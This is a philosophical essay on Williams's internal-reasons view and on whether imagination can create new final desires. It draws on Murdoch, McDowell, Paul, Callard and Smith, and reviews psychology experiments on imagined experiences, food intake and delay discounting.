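The British-Irish philosopher and novelist Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) would not have objected to holding imagination to a standard outside a person's desires. She thought that imagination helps people see what is really there, including what is good. Stern (2022), in *How is human freedom compatible with the authority of the Good?*, explains how this fits into her view of freedom. She opposed a picture, which she traced back to Kant, in which reason lays out the facts like merchandise in a shop and the will gives them value by choosing. She thought this left the will choosing for no particular reason. In her view, people are free when they see things properly and act accordingly. The usual obstacles are envy, fear and resentment, which keep people's attention on themselves.

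Murdoch used "imagination" broadly, for reflection that adds detail and colour to our sense of people and events and suggests possibilities beyond the strict facts. She distinguished it from fantasy, in which we see what suits us. In her best-known example, a mother-in-law, M, at first finds her daughter-in-law, D, vulgar, noisy and tiresomely juvenile. M then makes an effort to look again and comes to see D as refreshingly simple, gay and delightfully youthful. Murdoch says that M *discovers* this about D. Stern concludes that, on Murdoch's account, imagination makes us aware of reasons rather than creating them. The will still has a role, because paying attention takes effort, but by the time we have to choose, most of the deciding is done.

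An internalist can say of the same case that M already wanted to be fair and could enjoy high spirits in other people. Looking at D more carefully engaged these elements of her S, and she came to like D. The internalist can even keep the distinction between imagination and fantasy, since some pictures of D are more accurate than others. Both descriptions lead us to expect that careful attention will often change what people want, so we can't decide between them by observing that it does.

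Agreement wouldn't settle the matter either. If everyone who looked carefully at D warmed to her, Murdoch could say they had all seen the same thing, and an internalist could say that people's motivations overlap a good deal. Disagreement is more informative. Suppose N, D's aunt, looks at D as patiently as M does and knows as much, and D agrees that both women understand what she thinks and feels. N still finds D tiresome. An internalist can say that M and N respond to different things and that neither has made a mistake, but Murdoch has to say that N has missed something.

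To support that claim, we would need to find a fault in N's attention without relying on her verdict. Perhaps an old jealousy makes her stop listening whenever D talks about work. If we regularly found such faults in people who remained unmoved, and they changed their minds once the faults were gone, that would count in Murdoch's favour. If our only evidence that N hasn't seen D properly is that N doesn't like her, then "seeing properly" just means having the approved response, and the internalist explains the case with fewer assumptions.

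Murdoch might reject this test, because she held that "reality" is itself a normative word in such contexts. She could say that we can't describe in neutral terms what N misses, and that N misses D's charm as someone might miss a joke. This position is coherent, but it won't persuade an internalist who doubts that the charm exists apart from people's responses to it.

The answer may also depend on what people are imagining. If two friends picture a choir rehearsal equally well and only one wants to sing, hardly anyone would say that the other has missed something. It is harder to say that Williams's cruel husband has missed nothing if he pictures his wife's misery accurately and doesn't care. John McDowell thinks that such a man might need a conversion before he could see the reasons he has, while Williams would say that the man is cruel but sees the situation well enough.

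## How far imagination can carry someone from present desires

Williams and McDowell disagree about the cruel husband partly because they disagree about how a person can arrive at a new motivation. Williams tied reasons to deliberation, but if deliberation includes imagining, it is hard to say where deliberation ends. He raised this objection himself in *Internal and external reasons* and accepted it, writing that there are "no fixed boundaries on the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion". He thought this was a difficulty only for people who believe in external reasons.

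Whether the retired accountant has a reason to join a choir may depend on what counts as deliberation. She may have one if a winter of listening to recordings with a patient friend counts, but lack it if only ten minutes of picturing a rehearsal does. Williams accepted this vagueness. A vague claim can still be true, so he concluded only that having a reason covers a wider and less definite range of states than we might have supposed. He thought his opponents had to be more precise, because they want to call people who ignore external reasons irrational, and so must explain what rationality demands.

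This works against some of Williams's opponents but not against McDowell. McDowell can say that the husband is missing something without calling him irrational, so he can leave the limits of rational thought as vague as Williams does.

Williams also makes negative claims, and vagueness is more of a problem for them. He says that Owen Wingrave has no reason to enlist, and that a man who could never come to want his medicine has no reason to take it. These claims are true only if neither man has a sound deliberative route from his motivations to the action.

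### Showing that there is no route

Williams holds that A has a reason to φ only if sound deliberation could lead from A's motivational set, S, to a motivation to φ. Counting more kinds of steps as sound deliberation lets more people meet this condition and never excludes anyone who already met it. We might begin with correcting false beliefs and finding means, then add picturing outcomes, then hearing other people's stories, then years of apprenticeship. If we eventually counted every change that a human mind can undergo, the condition would rule out only reasons to do what A could never be brought to want. Williams's denial of external reasons would then exclude almost nothing, just as it would if S contained every disposition to form a desire.

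Critics can make two complaints here, one more serious than the other. The first is that we can never know that no route exists, since nobody can try out every course of thought. That is roughly true, and Williams partly admits it when he says that we are seldom likely to know such things about anyone. But a claim can be meaningful even if it is hard to check. Nobody can search every attic in Europe, yet it is meaningful to say that no copy of a certain play survives, and a long search that finds nothing is evidence for it.

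The more serious objection is that if D has no limits, the denial means nothing. Williams can answer that a vague boundary still has clear cases on either side. Noon is clearly not evening, even though evening doesn't begin at any particular minute. Using one standard treatment of vagueness, he could say that a person definitely lacks a reason if no route exists on any reasonable way of drawing the boundary, and that there is no definite answer between the clear cases. Owen would then definitely have no reason to enlist if only hypnosis could make him want to.

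That answer depends on there being some limit to what is reasonable. Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, suggests one with the idea of a person's "extendible" motivational set, which contains the motivations they could come to have without coercion or brainwashing. This set lies between their actual motivations and those they would have if they were free of all error and bias, and Wilson thinks we can grasp how far it reaches only through examples. She compares two societies with a cruel practice, where people in only one could come to reject it by thinking soundly from where they are now. We can understand that comparison without knowing exactly where deliberation ends.

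One of Wilson's examples is slavery in ancient Greece. Williams held, in his later work on the Greeks, that Aristotle's contemporaries had no alternative to slavery because they could see no other way to get the work done. Wilson infers that it was too much to expect them to reject it. In her account, attitudes changed as people found other solutions and as inventions such as printing helped slaves make their sufferings known. The slaves themselves presumably had no trouble picturing life without slavery, so what people could imagine depended on who was deliberating. It may also have depended on whom the deliberators were willing to listen to, which is hard to count as a limit on what a person *could* imagine.

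### Vague routes and vague desires

In *The indeterminacy of desire and practical reason*, Patrick Fleming argues that even if we knew exactly which steps belong in D, it might still be unclear what someone has reason to do, because the desires from which people deliberate can be indeterminate. He argues that this would remain true if deliberation followed strict rules. He neither defends nor attacks Williams's view that imagination makes the procedure itself indeterminate.

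Petra, who lives in Toronto, wants to be closer to her family in Split. She has never asked herself whether she wants to live near them or to get on better with them, which might be easier from across an ocean. According to Chan's *Moral Psychology Today* (2008), which introduces Fleming's paper, Fleming thinks there may be no fact for her to discover about which of these she wants. Both what a person wants and how much they want it can be unsettled.

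If that is right, imagination can help Petra form a desire, as opposed to uncovering a latent one. She pictures Sunday lunch at her mother's table and concludes that she wants to move back. If what she wanted was not settled before, picturing the lunch helped to settle it, even though it feels like a discovery. If she had pictured her mother going through Petra's kitchen cupboards instead, she might have concluded just as sincerely that she wanted better telephone calls.

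Better rules for deliberation wouldn't remove this kind of vagueness. Using Smith's systematic justification, Petra could ask which version of her wish fits best with everything else she wants, but Fleming replies that when values are plural and conflicting, such coherence may be neither achievable nor rational. There may be several fully rational people Petra could become, and she has to decide which to be. Fleming thinks she can still do so, though examining what is valuable won't always settle the matter for her.

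The distinction also matters when Williams concludes that someone has no reason to do something. When we wonder whether Owen could reason his way into joining the army, we are unsure what counts as reasoning, but his hatred of military life is definite. If a man has a vague wish to be decent, we may know what counts as reasoning and still be unable to say whether it would lead him to treat his wife better. In his case, it would be a mistake to say that he definitely has no reason to do so.

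### McDowell on conversion

Williams's argument against external reasons equates "considering the matter aright" with deliberating correctly. McDowell (2012), in *Might there be external reasons?* (first published in 1995), rejects that step. People learn what is kind or shameful through upbringing, not by reasoning from motives they had as infants, and if the upbringing goes well, they end up seeing situations correctly and caring about them accordingly. Someone whose upbringing went badly may not be persuadable by argument and may need something more like a conversion. If that person then sees things correctly, McDowell asks, why shouldn't we say that they have become aware of reasons they had all along?

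The proposal meets Williams's demand that reasons be able to explain actions, since the converted man acts for the reasons he now recognises. It also draws on Williams's own view that rational thought and conversion lie on a continuum. If no fixed boundary separates them, Williams can't exclude McDowell's cases just by saying that conversion is different in kind from rational thought.

Williams can reply that some of what we call conversion is closer to deliberation than McDowell's argument requires. Wilson recalls Thomas Nagel's remark that he could stop going to restaurants and give the money to charity, but that it would take an act of conversion. A man who says this probably already cares somewhat about hungry people. On Williams's view, he has a reason to give, but his stronger desire to eat out outweighs it, and the conversion would only change how much weight he gives that reason.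 McDowell's case is someone who starts with nothing from which the new concern could develop.

It is hard to say what distinguishes a conversion in which someone comes to see correctly from one in which he is swept away. Suppose one husband comes to care about his wife after years of indifference, and another, after a month with a charismatic preacher, comes to think that wives exist to obey. Each says that his eyes have been opened. McDowell can say that this is true only of the first man, but he has to rely on a view of how wives deserve to be treated. Relying on that view is reasonable, but it gives no independent help to anyone who doubts that there are facts about how wives deserve to be treated.

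Looking at how the conversion happened may help a little. *The Nature and Rationality of Conversion* examines what practical or epistemic justification a conversion can have, and argues that this depends partly on how the conversion comes about. If a man changes while paying closer attention to his wife, we have more reason to trust the change than if he changes because a preacher kept him awake for three nights. But the more McDowell relies on the process to tell good conversions from bad ones, the more the good ones resemble the imaginative deliberation that Williams already allowed.

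A further difficulty is that the husband, as he is now, should not always do what a well-brought-up man would do. A well-brought-up man would stay in the room and talk when his wife was angry with him, but this husband would start shouting, so he had better go for a walk. McDowell can accommodate this by saying that a person who saw the situation correctly would take the husband's temper into account. He still has to explain to Williams why the husband, who can't at present see any point in the resulting advice, has a reason to follow it.

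### The husband who doesn't care

In Williams's 1989 paper, someone tells a husband that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife, because she *is* his wife. The husband answers that he doesn't care, and nothing else the speaker tries changes his mind. In a passage quoted by the legal philosopher John Gardner, Williams explains why this case is awkward for his own view. We think we can blame a man for neglecting his wife even if he has no motivation to care about her. So if blame depends on reasons, it seems to depend on external ones.

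Vivid and accurate imagining can improve a person's understanding without giving him new desires. The husband might picture his wife's evenings alone in great detail and still not want to treat her better. Williams himself thought that people can enter into reasons they don't share. Queloz describes how Williams, in his later work, gave great importance to what he called the ethnographic stance, in which someone learns to think as the members of another culture think, and could even act out their deliberations, without adopting their values. Queloz compares this to an actor who plays the enraged Menelaus and goes home in a good mood. The husband could understand his wife's misery in this way, and might even use the understanding to hurt her more effectively.

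Williams suggested why we go on telling such people that they have reasons, and Queloz reports that Miranda Fricker has developed his suggestion into an account of "proleptic" claims, which are false when someone makes them but may make themselves true. If the husband wants the speaker's respect, hearing what the speaker expects may give him a motive to behave better, and the claim that he has a reason will then be correct. This is plausible for many people who say that they don't care, but it can't help with a man who wants nobody's respect. Where it does work, the husband is at first concerned with his own standing with the speaker and responds to his wife's loneliness only as a means to that, though his motive might grow into something better.

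Wilson proposes instead that a reason may belong to the person who offers it. When we tell the husband that he has a reason to be kind, we mean that kindness matters to us, or to our community, and would move us in his place. This explains why the statement sounds true to us and false to him. It also concedes Williams's whole point, since the reason still doesn't belong to the husband. Wilson adds that we blame people when, from our perspective, a reason should have been and *could* have been part of their motivations. We therefore still need to know which reasons could have become part of a person's motivations.

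Williams's position on this man is harsh but coherent. If years of argument, illness in the family and his wife's departure have all failed to move him, we have good evidence that no route exists. Long before that point, we would usually have grounds only to suspect it.

### Outcomes that nobody can picture beforehand

The husband can imagine the relevant facts but doesn't respond to them. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses people who can't imagine the relevant facts but would respond if they could. Some experiences, such as tasting an unfamiliar fruit for the first time, teach us something we couldn't have learned any other way. Some also change what we care about. Paul argues that having a first child often does both, and compares deciding whether to have one to deciding whether to become a vampire. Vampires all say that being a vampire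 is wonderful, but becoming one may have changed what they care about.

Ruth is deciding whether to have a child. She has looked after her nephew for a week, so she can picture the broken nights. But if Paul is right, she can't picture how it will feel to love this particular child, and that feeling may determine whether the nights seem worth it. If her imagining has to be accurate about the features that matter to her, it falls short, because the most important one is missing. On Paul's view, she also has no sound route left to follow in deliberation, because only having the child would supply what she lacks, and that isn't a step in deliberating about whether to have one.

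Ruth's future desires may not settle her choice, because they may depend on what she chooses. She may have one future in which she can't imagine life without her daughter and another in which she is glad to have kept her evenings, and in each she would approve of the choice that led to it. Wilson comes close to letting future desires decide the case of a suicidal teenager whom nobody can persuade that life will look different in three months. We can foresee that she will come to reject her present despair as a reason for dying, and Wilson thinks this justifies restraining her. But unlike Ruth, the teenager has only one future from which she can look back, the one in which she survives.

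Paul suggests that people in Ruth's position can choose by asking instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become. Williams could easily accept this. If Ruth is curious about parenthood, her S already contains a motive for finding out, and she needn't picture the result. But curiosity seems a weak reason to have a child, and many people who choose to have one care more about giving someone a life, or about their partner's hopes, than about what the experience will be like. Those concerns can also guide Ruth without her picturing the outcome.

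Paul may also exaggerate how little Ruth can know. She has probably loved someone helpless before, if only a grandparent in hospital, and she can ask parents who resemble her. This evidence could make it reasonable to expect that she would be glad to have the child. But she can believe this without yet wanting the child, and the feeling that would turn the belief into a desire may not come until later. Her experience seems to limit what she can imagine, however hard she tries.

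### Learning to want something

Agnes Callard, another American philosopher, argues in *Aspiration* (2018) that large changes in what we value often come from working towards a value that we don't yet properly grasp, rather than from a single decision or something that just happens to us. For example, a man signs up for a course on classical music. Long pieces bore him, and he has to bribe himself to stay awake, but he thinks that there is something in the music that he is failing to hear. He wouldn't be satisfied with a good mark if he got it without listening, but he doesn't yet love the music, or he wouldn't need the course.

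Williams has the obvious answer that the man wants to come to appreciate music and so has an internal reason to attend. Callard thinks this desire can't fully explain his reason. He would refuse a pill that made him enjoy whatever the orchestra played, because he wants to respond to what is good in the music, though he can't yet say what that is. Like Fricker, Callard uses the word "proleptic", but she means something different by it. She applies it to the reasons the man acts on, which he has now in an incomplete form and expects to understand only when he has become a different sort of listener.

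He can't have got this desire by imagining its object accurately, because anyone who could imagine hearing the music properly would already be almost able to hear it that way. But he can imagine a little beyond his present ability. In October he learns to follow the cello, which lets him imagine hearing two lines at once. By February he can hear both lines, and can imagine something else. Each step might pass any sensible test of soundness, yet together they lead him to a desire he couldn't have described at the start.

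This creates a problem for the idea of a sound route. If the man can soundly move from his outlook in October to his outlook in November, and from there to December's, it seems he can soundly reach the outlook he has the following June. Did he then already have June's reasons in October? Williams's remark that an unknown fact must be fairly close and immediate to give someone a reason suggests that he did not. He probably had a reason to take the next step, and further reasons came within reach as he took it. He also needed to hear the music in between, so he did not get there by deliberation alone.

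Small steps could also take the cruel husband far from his present desires, if he took the first one. But the music student starts by thinking that his boredom may be his own fault, and the husband has no such suspicion about his indifference. A person can therefore be close to a new value and still have no way to start moving towards it.

### Whether everyone would end up wanting the same things

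The vagueness of deliberation would matter much less if everyone who imagined fully came to share certain desires, whatever desires they started with. Even the husband might then have an internal reason to be kind.

The British philosopher R. M. Hare came close to claiming this. Smith (2025) describes his view in *The Ethics of Agency*. Hare asked people to imagine what an action would be like for each person it affects, one by one. He thought this would lead people to identify with everyone affected, and so to prefer whatever best satisfies all their preferences taken together. At first he admitted that some people would do this and still prefer something else, and he called them fanatics. Later he argued that this couldn't happen, relying on the principle that anyone who knows they would prefer something with a certain strength in a given situation already prefers, just as strongly, that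 it should happen in that situation.

Hare's principle doesn't hold for the recovering drinker, who now wants not to get the wine even if he later ends up in the bar craving it. Smith says the principle plainly isn't a conceptual truth. Hare could have offered it as a requirement of rationality instead, but he wanted to keep the Humean view that final desires are neither rational nor irrational, and he would have had to give that up.

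Smith's earlier claim, in *The Moral Problem* (1994), relied more on argument than on imagination. He held that something is desirable only if all possible agents whose beliefs and desires were beyond reasoned criticism would converge on wanting it. As Smith explains in his 2024 reconsideration of the book, even if all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident. He thought that people revise their beliefs when they debate what is desirable, and that coherence tends to bring their desires into line with those beliefs. He therefore expected ideal reasoners to agree eventually, as the debates improved.

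Smith now thinks that this route "leads to a dead end". To show why, he describes two excellent philosophers named Shinger and Shcanlon. Each examines the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them, and one ends up with utilitarian desires while the other doesn't. If there is a truth that ideal reasoners would reach, at least one of them must have started from bad premises. But Smith can't identify the bad premises as those that lead away from what ideal reasoners would want, because he was trying to show that there is such a thing. He once suggested that whichever philosopher was wrong would be guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he admits that he couldn't explain what either of these is without first assuming which philosopher was right.

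More imagination wouldn't obviously help. Both philosophers could picture equally well an innocent person's death and the suffering it would prevent, and still disagree about whether to allow the death. If Fleming is right about indeterminate desires, even one person might reach several different conclusions, so it would be surprising if all possible people reached the same one.

Smith's recent argument replaces the old one. It starts from the two abilities he used in his reply to Parfit, the ability to form beliefs and the ability to realise desires, and concludes that these abilities require certain final desires.

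1. Being an agent comes with its own standard, as being a parasite does, since some parasites are better than others at living off a host.
2. An ideal agent has both abilities to the highest degree and exercises them robustly, which means that its success doesn't depend on luck.
3. Agents exist over time. If someone merely happens not to want to deceive their later self or let their abilities decay, their later success is a matter of luck. An ideal agent must therefore want to keep its abilities and not to interfere with its own later use of them.
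4. Other agents pose the same danger. A person might be safe because others' desires happen to fit with theirs, or because they can dominate the others or live far away from them, but that is luck too. Ideal agents must therefore live among other ideal agents, all of whom want everyone to have these abilities and want not to interfere with anyone's use of them.
5. Someone who lacks these desires falls short as an agent and is open to criticism, whatever else they want.

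Smith concludes that Williams's view contradicts itself. On Smith's reconstruction, Williams lets ideal agents have any final desires, but also defines ideal agents in a way that requires them to have certain ones.

The argument's fourth step is the least convincing. A swimmer is safer in a pool where nobody holds other people under, but it doesn't follow that wanting others to stay afloat is part of swimming well. Smith would say that agency is different because an ideal agent's success mustn't depend on its surroundings. But the success of his ideal agents depends on their living among other ideal agents. He can reply that their success is still less fragile than it would be if their neighbours could want anything at all. That shows that a world of such agents would be a better place to be an agent, but Williams could agree and still ask why it gives the husband, who lives in this world,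 a reason to change.

Even if the argument works, it establishes far fewer shared desires than Smith once hoped for. An ideal version of each person would have these shared desires, but the rest of its desires would build on what that person already wants. The husband would be open to criticism if his treatment of his wife kept her from living as she wishes. The accountant could either join the choir or stay at home, and Petra would still have to decide about Split.

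## Experiments on imagining and wanting

The accountant, the villager and the cruel husband are invented, so philosophers can make them want whatever their argument requires. Psychologists have measured what happens to real people's preferences when they imagine things. Their experiments mostly concern small matters, such as how much someone likes a familiar street or how many sweets they eat. But experimenters can show that imagining caused the differences they measured, because they decide at random what each person imagines.

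Psychologists distinguish how much people want something, meaning how motivated they are to get it, from how much they like it, meaning how pleasant they find it. After a large dinner, someone can agree that the cheesecake is delicious but not want to eat any. The distinction resembles Smith's division of a final desire into a motivational disposition and a disposition to feel pleasure. Many experiments measure only wanting or only liking.

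### Coming to like a place or a person

In *Forming attitudes via neural activity supporting affective episodic simulations*, Benoit, Paulus and Schacter (2019) tested whether people can come to like a place by imagining a friend there. They asked each participant to list 100 places and 150 people they knew, and to rate how much they liked each one from 1 to 9. The experimenters chose 28 places that the participant felt neutral about and paired each at random with somebody the participant either liked very much or disliked. In a brain scanner, participants imagined meeting each person at the paired place. They imagined each meeting three times, adding detail as they went. Afterwards they rated all the people and places again.

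Participants' liking rose more for places where they had imagined meeting people they liked than for places where they had imagined meeting people they disliked. The average difference between the two increases was 0.87 times its standard deviation across participants, which is large for a psychology experiment. The result is based on only 18 of the 30 participants, because two fell asleep and ten moved their heads too much. The researchers then registered a plan to repeat the experiment, ran it with 30 new people, and found a difference of 0.69. The second experiment also corrected a flaw in the first, in which participants had known the liked people better than the disliked ones.

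Oddly, participants also came to like the places where they had imagined meeting people they disliked, though the increase was smaller than for places imagined with people they liked. Perhaps people warm to anything they picture repeatedly, as they often do to things they see repeatedly. Benoit and colleagues couldn't check this, because their experiment included no places that participants imagined with neutral people or didn't imagine at all. The experiment therefore shows that whom people imagine meeting in a place affects how much they come to like it, but not that unpleasant imaginings make them like it less.

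Places were paired with people at random, so those paired with friends are unlikely to have had more hidden appeal from the start. The extra liking for them was therefore probably new, but it had an obvious source in the participants' affection for their friends. Activity in a region at the front of the brain rose with how much participants liked the person they were imagining, and it predicted how much their liking for the place would increase. The group interprets this as value passing from the person to the place.

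Participants rated the place rather than the prospect of meeting a friend there, so they may have come to like it for its own sake. Nobody tested whether they would still like it if they fell out with the friend. It is also hard to say that they had good reason to like the place more, since imagining a meeting at a bus shelter doesn't make the shelter any better, and the friend may never go there.

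In *Simulation-based learning influences real-life attitudes*, Paulus, Dabas and colleagues (2022) found that imagining such meetings also strengthened people's existing associations between the person and the place. The group's most recent experiment examined how people come to prefer one acquaintance to another. In *Learning from imagined experiences via an endogenous prediction error*, Dabas, Bruckner and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 49 people, each of whom named six acquaintances they felt neutral about. In each of 96 trials, participants chose between two acquaintances and then spent eight seconds imagining a scene with the one they had chosen. For two of the acquaintances, 80% of the scenes were pleasant, such as Sally wishing the participant well on their birthday. For another two, only 30% were pleasant, and the rest were neutral or unpleasant, such as Sally returning the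 participant's bicycle broken. The last two acquaintances never appeared in the task and served as the comparison that the 2019 experiments had lacked.

A standard model of learning from rewards described participants' choices well. Let Q be how much the participant currently values an acquaintance, and let r be 1 if the imagined scene felt pleasant and 0 if it didn't. After each scene,

new Q = Q + α(r − Q),

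where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the person learns. The difference r − Q is the "prediction error", the amount by which the scene was better or worse than the person expected. Q starts at 0.5. If α is 0.2, one pleasant scene with Sally raises her value to 0.6 and a second raises it to 0.68. The second adds less because the participant now expects more of her. If she then returns the bicycle broken, her value drops to about 0.54. This model fitted the choices of 32 of the 49 participants better than any of four alternatives, one of which assumed that people simply repeat their earlier choices.

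The choices alone are weak evidence of desire, because the task was to pick the person likelier to bring a pleasant scene. Someone who kept choosing Sally may only have learned how the task worked. The liking ratings, which participants gave outside the scanner, are better evidence. Participants' liking for the people from the mostly pleasant scenes rose relative to their liking for the two acquaintances who never appeared. Participants who had chosen these people more often also tended to show a larger increase in liking (correlation of 0.40).

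The pleasure again came from existing attitudes, since people already enjoy birthday wishes and dislike getting their bicycles back broken. Sally had done neither. If she really had remembered the participant's birthday, that would be a sensible reason to like her more, but the experimenters had invented this kindness.

Participants didn't come to like the other two acquaintances any less. Dabas and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant scenes may have been too mild or not vivid enough, or that repeated imagining may have raised liking and hidden a drop. Neither experiment shows people losing a liking they already had, the way the villager lost his enthusiasm for the resort.

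### Imagining eating

There is better evidence that imagining can reduce wanting. *Thought for Food* (Morewedge, Huh and Vosgerau, 2010) found in five experiments that people who repeatedly imagined eating a food then ate less of it. In one design, described in the review *Mental Imagery and Food Consumption*, people imagined eating 3 M&M's, eating 30, or, in the control group, putting coins into a laundry machine. They were then given real M&M's, and those who had imagined eating 30 ate the least. The effect was specific to the food, so imagining eating M&M's did not make people eat less cheese. The amounts eaten were small, about two grams after imagining 30 M&M's and about four grams after imagining three, according to Live Science's *To Eat Less, Imagine Every Bite*.

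Morewedge and colleagues concluded that people ate less because they wanted the food less, not because they found it less palatable. They attributed this to habituation, the same decline in response that makes the tenth real chocolate less tempting than the first. So imagining can change motivation while leaving liking roughly the same. In the experiments with places and acquaintances, participants reported more liking, but nobody measured whether they would make an effort to visit the place or see the person.

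The result also bears on Smith's requirement that people be motivated to pursue what they enjoy imagining for its own sake. Someone who has imagined eating 30 M&M's may still think of them with pleasure yet feel little urge to eat one. That would violate the requirement, but it would be strange to call them incoherent when we wouldn't say the same of someone who is full. Smith could reply that they still have a weaker disposition to eat M&M's and would feel the urge again tomorrow.

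That reply seems right, so the experiments don't show anyone losing a final desire. People who have had enough chocolate for one afternoon still care about chocolate. The villager lost his desire because he grasped what the resort would be like, but these participants learned nothing about M&M's that made them less worth eating.

*Mental imagery interventions reduce subsequent food intake* reports two later studies that found the effect with other foods, gummy bears and walnuts. The first also extended it to different numbers of repetitions. The second gave some initial evidence that the effect is weaker in people who have just used up their capacity for self-control on something else.

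More often, thinking about food has the opposite effect. *Effects of Imagined Consumption and Simulated Eating Movements on Food Intake* notes that the mere thought of a favourite dish can make people hungrier and make their mouths water. Morewedge told Live Science that thinking of a food increases appetite, while imagining eating it reduces appetite. Repetition also matters, since imagining eating just three M&M's didn't produce habituation.

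This is awkward for the idea that imagining something properly reveals whether one wants it. Suppose the accountant pictures one rehearsal and longs to join the choir, then pictures thirty in a row and feels she has had enough. She may have pictured the rehearsal accurately and in detail both times. It would be natural to trust her first response and put the second down to tiredness, but the pictures alone give her no reason to do so. She also has to know how her responses work, for example that they fade with repetition and recover after a break.

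### Waiting for a larger reward

The largest body of evidence concerns how imagining the future affects people's patience. Psychologists call the tendency to value a reward less the later it comes "delay discounting". A common model of it is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay, V is what the reward is worth to the person now, and k measures their impatience. Suppose someone can have £50 today or £100 in 30 days. If k is 0.05 per day, the later £100 is worth £40 to them now, so they take the £50. If k is 0.02, it is worth £62.50 and they wait.

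In a typical experiment, people vividly imagine possible future events in their lives, such as a wedding in six months' time, and then choose between a smaller, earlier benefit and a larger, later one. *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking* (Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit, 2021) combined 174 results from 48 articles on choices about money or health. Imagining the future shifted people towards the later, larger benefit by an average of 0.44 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.55). The effect remained after correcting for journals' tendency to publish successful experiments, and it was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the choice. A more recent meta-analysis, *Episodic future thinking improves intertemporal choice and food choice* (Colton, Connors and colleagues, 2024), found that imagining the future improved both patience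 and food choices in people with higher weight.

Imagining seems to need a future setting to have this effect. Duff, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *A fragile effect*, tested whether recalling past events would work as well. In their first experiment, remembering reduced discounting on one measure but not on another. In the second, it did no better than a counting task, and in the third it made no difference. So bringing a detailed scene to mind is not enough to make people reliably more patient.

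Pleasure doesn't fully explain the effect either. *Putting prospection into practice*, a review of methods, describes an experiment by Lin and Epstein in which people imagined either present or future events, some neutral and some positive. Imagining future events reduced discounting more than imagining present ones, and neutral future events worked about as well as positive ones. Rösch and colleagues, however, found a larger effect for positive events, and a single experiment can easily miss a modest difference. *Episodic future thinking modulates delay discounting in individuals with problematic substance use* (Chen, Wang and Fan, 2026) suggests that imagining the future may lead people to consider a longer stretch of time when they choose.

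On either explanation, people give more weight to something they already wanted. Everyone in these experiments presumably preferred £100 to £50 before they imagined anything. The participant who pictures a wedding may become more willing to save for it, but she doesn't acquire a desire for money or a desire to attend weddings. These results support Hume's view that a definite idea moves us more than a vague one, and fit Sinhababu's claim that vivid images strengthen existing desires.

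Picturing a goal can also discourage people. *The Experience of Goals and Rewards in Young People Who Self-Harm*, a study based on participants' own accounts, found that these young people pictured only distant goals. Doing so was mostly unhelpful and distressing for them because it made the goals seem more uncertain and out of reach. Even when they imagined pleasure and satisfaction, they could become more aware of the distance between who they were and who they wanted to be. They may have wanted their goals just as much while losing hope of reaching them.

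### People with little or no mental imagery

If imagining changes what people want, those who can't form mental images might develop fewer or weaker new desires. *A Systematic Review of Aphantasia* reports that Zeman and colleagues introduced the word "aphantasia" in 2015 for absent or greatly reduced mental imagery. *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* estimates that about 2–5% of people cannot form visual images at will.

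No experiment appears to have directly compared how people with and without aphantasia come to want things. Cavedon-Taylor (2022), in *Aphantasia and psychological disorder*, raises the related question of whether aphantasia protects people against addiction, but leaves it for future research. If it did, that would suggest that images help keep cravings strong, but it wouldn't show that people need images to start wanting something.

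Everyday life already counts against that stronger claim. The participants in *Living and learning with a blind mind's eye* were college students, so they had presumably wanted a degree, or at least something it would lead to. But people may be able to imagine a situation, in the sense Williams needs, without visualizing it. Someone with aphantasia might think through a choir rehearsal in words, or feel a trace of the excitement of singing with others.

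The experiment on acquaintances offers indirect evidence that vividness matters. Dabas and colleagues used brain activity to estimate how vividly people imagined each scene. The scenes were more vivid for the acquaintances whom participants came to like more, and among the scenes with those acquaintances, the more vivid ones also felt more strongly pleasant or unpleasant. But pleasant scenes may be easier to picture vividly. Reading the sentence may also have been enough for participants to learn that Sally wished them well, without imagining the scene. However, activity in a brain region involved in learning from rewards matched the whole eight seconds of imagining better than it matched the moment when the sentence appeared. A group that read the sentences without imagining the scenes would have been a more direct check.

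Illnesses that impair people's ability to imagine the future are an uncertain guide to whether imagining affects what people want. In *Scoping review of episodic future thinking and delay discounting* (2026), Dubois, Kim and colleagues examine evidence on whether poor imagining and steep discounting of future rewards occur together in Alzheimer's disease, depression and post-traumatic stress disorder. Even where they do, one need not cause the other. Depression, for instance, can leave a person both unable to picture next summer and doubtful that it will be worth waiting for.

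People with aphantasia could do the acquaintance task. If they came to like Sally as much as other people do, mental pictures would not be necessary for this kind of change. If they didn't, we would still need to know whether they lacked only the pictures or also any sense of what the scenes would be like.

### How to test for a new final desire

None of these experiments shows that imagining gave anyone a lasting final desire with no earlier source. In the 2019 and 2025 experiments, participants gave their final ratings in the same session as they did the imagining, so any new liking may have been short-lived. Some effects of imagining do seem to last. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2022) reports that thinking oneself into another person's traits or experiences durably changes how people see their own. But a change in self-image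 doesn't necessarily bring a new desire. Someone might come to think of herself as more adventurous, for example, without coming to want any adventures.

A better test could use thirty activities that few people have tried, such as bell-ringing or building dry-stone walls. Some weeks beforehand, the researchers would ask participants about their general tastes without mentioning the activities, since mentioning them might prompt participants to imagine them. Each participant would then draw one activity at random. Half would picture doing it, using an accurate description, and half would study the same facts without picturing anything. To measure wanting rather than liking, the researchers could see how many hours of dull work people would do in exchange for lessons. Six months later, they could offer lessons again on the same terms.

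If those who had pictured their activity worked longer for it, imagining would have added something that the facts alone did not. The resulting desire could still be instrumental. A woman who pictured the bell tower might only want company, which the researchers could test by telling her that she would be practising alone. Or she might just want to try something new, in which case she should be happy to swap bell-ringing for walling. If she turned down the swap, wanted to ring bells even by herself, and still wanted to six months later, it would be reasonable to say that she wanted it for its own sake.

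We would still need to ask where the desire came from. Participants' answers to the earlier questions might predict which activity they took to. For example, people who enjoyed seeing separate things fit together might come to want bell-ringing, and people who liked heavy outdoor work might come to want walling. That result would support the reply suggested earlier on Williams's behalf, that new final desires can grow out of broader dispositions already in a person's S.

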